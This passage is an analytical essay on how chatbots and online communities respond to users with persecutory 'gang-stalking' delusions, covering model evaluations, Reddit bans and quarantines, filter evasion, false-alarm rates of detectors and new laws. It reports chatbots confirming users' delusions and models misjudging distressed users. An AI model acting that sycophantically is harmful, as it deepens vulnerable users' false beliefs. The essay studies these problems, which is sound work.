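That method depends on the model's judgement, which was often poor. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 62% of the messages from merely distressed users as delusional, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional ones. A false label would be serious for someone who really is being stalked. The white-van reply in the last column partly avoids this problem because it suits users whether or not they are deluded. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusional language slowed the growth of that language, but such a score could also count a victim's report as a symptom.

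Non-collusive empathy means being kind as well as not agreeing with the delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally unlikely to confirm a delusion, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' emotions, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. People agree less about kindness than about safety, and the model that did the scoring matched human raters poorly on dismissiveness. The invented users had spiritual delusions or delusions about AI, and none felt persecuted.

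### Why arguing may work for conspiracy theories and not for delusions

The clinical advice to avoid blunt contradiction seems to conflict with research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against their reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots that argued against a theory again lowered belief in it.

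The participants did not withdraw when a chatbot told them they were wrong, so contradiction doesn't always backfire. Its replies were polite and detailed, and addressed each person's own evidence. A flat "gang-stalking isn't real" has none of these qualities. A more careful argument might work better with some targeted individuals, especially those who are still unsure.

The results may not extend to persecutory delusions. Conspiracy theories are mostly about public events, and a model's training data includes thousands of pages on those. A model can explain how fire weakens steel to someone who thinks explosives brought down the twin towers, but it has no information about whose van was parked outside the user's house last night. It could argue that a campaign involving thousands of people would be expensive and hard to hide, but the user could agree and still be afraid of the van.

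A targeted individual might also take the rebuttal as part of the campaign against them. Unlike someone who gives up a theory about the moon landings, a frightened person who stops watching the street feels they are risking their life. The Feeling Safe programme tries to reduce that sense of risk, which may be why its patients spent so much more time on safety than on reasoning.

None of the model tests measured how a reply affected a frightened person's belief. They compared replies with clinical advice, which is sensible but rests partly on experience with conversations between people. To measure the effect, researchers could start with volunteers who have mild suspicions and a clinician to call on. Each volunteer could be randomly assigned to a chatbot that argues politely, one that asks questions like those about the van, or one that talks about everyday things as the befriending psychologists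 did. The researchers would need to measure fear and contact with friends as well as conviction, and count how many people in each group stopped replying.

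## Moderating communities and moderating chatbots

The company that runs a chatbot largely determines whether a frightened user gets a careful reply. Companies that host online communities have faced similar choices for longer. They have closed or hidden forums, filtered the words used in them and added warnings, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Most of that research concerns communities built around hatred, politics or eating disorders. Reddit threatens in its sitewide rules to ban communities that incite violence or promote hate, and a forum where people share suspicions about passing cars normally does neither. Its members are looking for help, and any harm falls mostly on them and their families. Communities that promote eating disorders are more similar in that respect.

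No one seems to have studied what happens when a platform restricts a gang-stalking forum. In their review of gang-stalking research, Heringer and colleagues called for work on whether the forums keep people from getting treatment.

### Closing a forum

In June 2015, Reddit closed a forum with over 150,000 subscribers that mocked fat people, and later that summer it closed a racist one with over 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked the people who had posted at least five times in these forums, 22,211 in the first and 3,347 in the second. To estimate what would have happened without the bans, they matched each person with someone who used similar forums and had an account of similar age, popularity and activity.

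After the ban, 21.2% of the first forum's users stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10.5% of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19.3% and 15.7%. Those who stayed were about as active as expected from their matches, but they used far fewer hateful words. The gap in hateful word use between them and their matches shrank by 91% for the first forum and 81% for the racist forum on a hand-checked word list, and by 82% and 59% on a longer, automatically generated list.

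Many of these people became more active in other forums, but the researchers found no significant rise in hateful language there. Replacement forums died out within weeks, or Reddit closed them too.

Part of the fall in hateful words could have happened without anyone changing their views. The researchers built their word lists from the banned forums' own vocabulary, and the pre-ban figures apparently include posts in those forums. A person who used slurs only there would show a steep fall because the forums had closed.

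Fewer slurs still benefit everyone else on the site. Reddit reported a similar benefit in 2020, when it banned nearly 7,000 forums and counted 18% fewer users posting hateful content (Vincent, 2020, *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*). But word counts would be a poor measure of whether banning a gang-stalking forum had succeeded, because a member who loses the forum may stop writing "perps" and be just as frightened, with fewer people to talk to.

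A chatbot company can suspend one person's account or withdraw a whole model. Withdrawing a model is more like closing a forum, because all its users lose it on the same day. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and removed it again in February 2026. Some users had become attached to it, much as forum members become attached to one another, but each could carry on alone with another chatbot, without having to find the other users again.

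### Where people go afterwards

Closing a forum can also push its members to a site with fewer rules. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Reddit banned a forum for incels in November 2017, and in February 2020 it stopped most members of The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. The researchers used more than six million posts to compare the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after it.

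Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for the incels. The remaining members posted more often on average, mainly because the most active members were the ones who moved. The researchers found 8,651 people from The_Donald and 286 from the incel community who used the same name on both sites. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted about 43% and 31% less, respectively, after moving.

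The most active quarter of these members cut their posting by about three quarters, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues take this as evidence that the bans did not energise a dedicated core. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who post unusually often in one four-month period tend to post less in the next anyway.

The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its usual enemies, the share rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase, and then gradually fell. The incel community showed no significant change in toxicity. Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues describe the evidence on community bans as partial and mixed in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, which seems fair. They propose tracking a community's unusual words after a ban to help identify its members, not to measure harm. Researchers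 could track "perps" and "V2K" in this way if a gang-stalking forum ever closed.

Targeted individuals already have their own websites they could move to. They would probably meet fewer sceptics there than on Reddit, where people who doubt the campaign can join the discussion.

Chatbot users can switch services much more easily than a community can. A community loses members when it moves because a new site is of little use until others arrive, but a new chatbot works just as well with one user. The new chatbot may also endorse a user's delusion more often, since models differ greatly in how often they do this. Some models run on a person's own computer, where no company can moderate the conversation.

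A strict refusal can therefore do more harm than an imperfect reply. Suppose a company's chatbot confirms a user's persecutory belief in 10% of its replies. The company then makes it refuse to discuss the subject, and a fifth of the affected users leave for a chatbot that confirms the belief in 60% of its replies. The average across all affected users rises to 12%, but a company that studies only its own conversations would see the rate fall to zero. With these invented numbers, refusing makes things worse whenever more than one in six users leaves.

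Leaving a chatbot sometimes helps. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, stopped believing he had made a mathematical discovery after he took his idea from ChatGPT to Gemini.

### Making a community harder to find

Reddit also has a milder measure, called a quarantine. Members can keep posting in a quarantined forum, but visitors see a warning page and must choose to continue, and the forum no longer appears in Reddit's search results, recommendations or general feeds.

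*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two of the largest forums that Reddit had quarantined: The Red Pill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, and The_Donald, which had over 750,000. The researchers compared the six months before and after each quarantine, and used 100 other forums per case to account for wider trends on Reddit.

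| Forum and measure | Newcomers | Posting | Hostile language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Red Pill, quarantined 2018 | −79.5% | −52.4% among existing members | Little change |
| The_Donald, quarantined 2019 | −58% | +3.8% among existing members, possibly chance | Little change |
| The_Donald, restricted 2020 | About −30% | −55% in daily posts | More toxic |
| Incels, banned 2017 | About −150% | −73% in daily posts | No significant change in toxicity |

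The last two rows come from the study of migration by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. They fitted a trend line to each period, measured the drop between the lines on the day of the ban, and divided it by the average for the whole earlier period. The incel forum had been growing quickly, so by the time Reddit closed it, its number of newcomers was well above that average and could fall by more than 100% of it.

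Quarantines kept new people out but did little to change how existing members wrote. YouTube likewise reported that after it began recommending videos about the QAnon conspiracy theory less often, recommendations led to 80% fewer views of prominent ones (Fortune, 2020). YouTube's figure leaves out views from people who followed a link or searched for the videos.

The most useful effect of quarantining a gang-stalking forum might be to keep away newcomers who so far have only a suspicion. But hiding the forum would also deprive them of company, and members might well take the quarantine as part of the cover-up. Reddit's standard warning about offensive content would be an odd thing to show someone looking for help.

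A chatbot can lead users to a forum, even though it has no front page from which to remove one. Suppose a user describes coughs and parked cars and asks what is going on. If the chatbot answers that some people call this gang-stalking, it gives the user a name they may adopt and a search term that leads to the forums. A developer could train the model not to offer the term unprompted. Someone who asks about gang-stalking by name should still get a straight answer, because they already know the term and can look it up elsewhere.

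Companies can also limit how long a conversation runs or how much a model retains from earlier ones, which Au Yeung and colleagues list among the possible safeguards. These limits would interrupt a shared story that has built up over weeks. But a session limit may cut someone off while they are in distress, whereas a quarantine mostly affects people who have not yet joined the community.

### Spellings that get past a filter

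Instagram tried to restrict communities that promote eating disorders by blocking searches for some of their tags and attaching advisories to others. Chancellor and colleagues studied the aftermath in *Thyghgapp* (an altered spelling of "thigh gap"), using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users got round the restrictions by changing the spelling of their tags, and the variants grew more elaborate over time.

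The researchers found 15% to 30% more participation and support around the altered tags, along with more content about self-harm. This doesn't prove that the restrictions made the community worse. People who bother to invent a new spelling are probably more committed than those who give up, so the altered tags may have gathered the most committed users.

Gerrard's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes how users later avoided hashtags and other written clues that would link their posts to the community. This leaves moderators, and anyone who wants to offer help, with much less to search for. Gerrard also points out that much of the content is ambiguous.

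Altered spellings are less effective against a language model, which can usually work out what "g4ngst4lking" means. The larger difference is that most people with persecutory delusions tell the chatbot openly what they think is happening, because they want an answer. But if every mention of gang-stalking brings up a helpline or a refusal, they can learn to leave it out. A user who asks only how to tell whether a car is following them gets a practical list, and the chatbot lacks the details that might have prompted a gentler reply.

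A chatbot filter on the word "gang-stalking" would also block psychiatrists, journalists, relatives of people who believe they are targeted, and people who have begun to doubt the belief. Filtering "stalking" would be worse because it would block people in real danger.

### Warnings and links to help

Instagram's advisories and Reddit's quarantine pages warn people before they view content. The quarantine study can't show how much of the drop in newcomers came from the warning page, because Reddit removed the forums from search on the same day. Most of the drop could have come from people never finding the forums.

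Chatbot companies have built similar notices. In August 2025, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In December 2025, Anthropic described an automatic detector that brings up a banner linking to helplines when a conversation with Claude shows signs of suicide or self-harm. There seems to be no published test of whether people with persecutory beliefs use such links.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. A suicide helpline doesn't match the problem of someone who thinks strangers are coming for them, and a link to a psychiatrist may look like an attempt to discredit them. A service for stalking victims would seem more relevant to the user. It would help those who really are being stalked, and its staff already talk to people whose accounts are hard to verify. But such services might not be able to handle the extra calls.

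Unlike a fixed page, a chatbot can at least adapt its suggestion to the conversation. It can ask whether the user has slept, and mention seeing a doctor about sleep. But a notice from the company in the middle of a chat may look like an interruption by someone who has been reading along.

### Rules about how members reply

Some forums let people discuss delusions but restrict what others may say about them. One support forum for people with schizophrenia lists its rules in a post titled *The old forum rules which we are using as a guideline*, edited in January 2026. Members may discuss unusual beliefs only to seek help in overcoming them. Moderators close a thread if it turns into an attempt to convince others that a delusion is true. They also close debates about aliens, government conspiracies and simulated worlds, because these can set off other members' delusions.

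Members are also not supposed to tell each other to stop a medication or cut someone out of their lives. The moderators prefer members to phrase advice as a suggestion or a personal experience. The warnings about relatives and psychiatrists in some gang-stalking guides would break this rule.

These rules suit people who have chosen to join a schizophrenia forum. A gang-stalking forum that adopted all of them would lose most of its members, and someone certain of the persecution would probably see a closed thread as censorship. Narrower rules could ban advice against medical care, accusations against named people and encouragement to confront strangers. Members could follow those without agreeing that the campaign is imaginary. A rule protecting polite disagreement might also help, since the forum studied in *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System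 (Gangstalking)* already had some members who saw gang-stalking as a mental disorder. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these rules changes what people believe.

Developers give chatbots similar rules through training and through standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In instructions published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude to avoid reinforcing beliefs that seem to arise from mania or psychosis, and to share its concerns openly without talking down to the user. Claude could also suggest that the user talk to a professional or someone they trust.

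The schizophrenia forum also limits repeated posts. Its moderators explain that some members feel compelled to raise the same thought repeatedly, that no reply satisfies them for long, and that everyone ends up feeling rejected. A chatbot will keep analysing the white van however many times the user asks. A developer could train it to notice the repetition and talk about the worry instead of producing another analysis. Unlike the forum, a chatbot has no other members to exhaust, so the repetition takes up only the user's own time and sleep.

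### More control and fewer witnesses

A forum moderator usually acts after a member has posted something. A chatbot's provider has more control than Reddit has ever had over what its members write to each other, because it shapes every reply before the user sees it. The provider can therefore make the model less sycophantic for all users at once, without judging who is ill or reporting or singling out anyone.

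But forum posts are visible to other members. The schizophrenia forum's staff don't have time to read every post, so they rely on members to flag the bad ones. In a private chat, only the user sees the reply, and few people report a chatbot for agreeing with them. Au Yeung and colleagues want developers to give families a way to report harmful replies. That would help in some cases, though relatives often learn about the conversations only after a crisis.

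Providers therefore turn to automatic detectors. These can be useful, but they have a problem with numbers that no amount of goodwill removes.

### Sixteen false alarms for each person found

OpenAI's estimate was that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would give these results:

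| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 700 users who show signs | 630 | 70 |
| 999,300 users who do not | 9,993 | 989,307 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flagged users, or about 6%, show the signs, so the detector raises almost 16 false alarms for each person it correctly flags. It wrongly flags only 1% of unaffected users, but there are more than a thousand times as many of them as affected users. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to cut that rate to about 0.06%.

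Among 800 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week and still miss 56,000. If a trained reviewer spent ten minutes on each case, the company would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers.

A second detector could check everyone the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 85% of the people flagged twice would be true cases, but the pair would miss 19% of affected users instead of 10%. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a novelist wrongly flagged by one detector for a chapter about a conspiracy would probably be flagged by the next one too.

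The company would probably also raise fewer false alarms if it watched for change over several weeks, since a worsening delusion should keep producing signs, while a one-off odd message should not be followed by more. But this would require storing and analysing more of people's private conversations.

### What should happen to a flagged user

The more a response could hurt someone, the surer the company needs to be that the flag is right. A flag that is right 6% of the time is good enough if it only makes the chatbot ask whether anyone has threatened the user and whether there is someone they trust, because the 16 people flagged by mistake for each correct flag lose only a few seconds. It is far too unreliable to justify suspending an account or sending the police.

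The mistakes would also fall heavily on people who really are being stalked. Like targeted individuals, they write about being followed, hidden trackers and police officers who don't believe them. If 1,000 of the million users have a real stalker and the detector wrongly flags half of them, the overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to about 1.05%. A company that checked only the overall rate would conclude that its detector worked well. It would have to test the detector separately on accounts from stalking victims, ideally with help from the organisations that support them.

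A mistaken flag could seem to confirm to a stalking victim what the police have already implied, that they are imagining the stalking. If the company locked the account, the victim could also lose the record of incidents they had been keeping in the chat.

Privacy is an unusually awkward problem here because some users may already fear surveillance. If they learn that a stranger at a technology company really has read their messages, this could seem to confirm their wider belief and make later reassurance harder to accept. Hiding the review would be worse if they found out. It seems better to tell all users in advance what a machine scans, when a person may read their messages, and what that person can do. It also seems better to let software change the tone of a reply without any human reading the messages.

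Au Yeung and colleagues suggest keeping secure logs of conversations, like a flight recorder, so that investigators could examine a chatbot's part in a harmful act. They recognise that such logs would hold some of the most sensitive things people write. A log under the user's own control would carry less risk, but relatives or courts might be unable to get it.

Arranging human help is harder than sending a referral message. The schizophrenia forum forbids posts about imminent suicide partly because its members are anonymous and the staff can't find them. SANE Forums' *Your feedback needed* (2024), which sets out guidelines for an Australian mental health community, likewise tells members to seek emergency help elsewhere. A chatbot company may know a customer's name and payment details, so it could sometimes find the person and can less easily avoid deciding whether to act.

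OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who may contact the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. A threshold based on danger makes more sense than one based on delusion, since very few people with persecutory beliefs are violent. Sending officers to someone who believes the police are part of a campaign against them could terrify that person and endanger everyone present.

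Contacting relatives instead is also difficult, because a user may already suspect their sister, for example, and would see a message to her from a chatbot company as proof. The company could invite users, while they are well, to name a contact and choose what would prompt a message. That wouldn't reach people who trust nobody, but it would keep the company from choosing someone the user fears.

### What governments have asked for

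In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character Technologies and xAI. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public", as Au Yeung and colleagues quote the letter. They asked the companies to run safety tests before release, allow audits by outsiders who could publish their findings freely, and directly notify users who had received harmful replies of this kind.

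The letter's signatories can sue under the consumer protection laws they enforce, though the letter itself is not a law. Outside audits would fill a gap, since most figures on how well companies' safeguards work come from the companies themselves. Notifying users is more doubtful for persecutory beliefs, because a targeted individual might conclude that somebody had pressured the company to retract what its chatbot had told them.

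Two state laws on companion chatbots have since taken effect, New York's in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both target chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user, and both require a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California requires such reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows to be minors. California's law also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

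Neither law requires a company to detect delusions or to stop a chatbot from agreeing with them. A woman who tells a chatbot every night that strangers are following her, but never mentions harming herself, would not trigger the crisis procedure. The reminders would do little for her either, because she already knows that she is talking to a machine. That may be why she trusts it more than her neighbours.

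False alarms are one reason for lawmakers to be careful about adding a duty to detect delusions. A company penalized for every case it missed would lower its threshold and flag even more novelists and stalking victims. A duty to test models for agreement with delusions before release would not require anyone to diagnose users. In August 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues were still calling for formal rules that would require disclosure, allow outside audits and make companies report incidents. They also suggest that Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report side effects of medicines, could collect reports of psychological harm from chatbots. Like the reports on drugs, these would show what kinds of harm people suspect, but not how often chatbots cause them.
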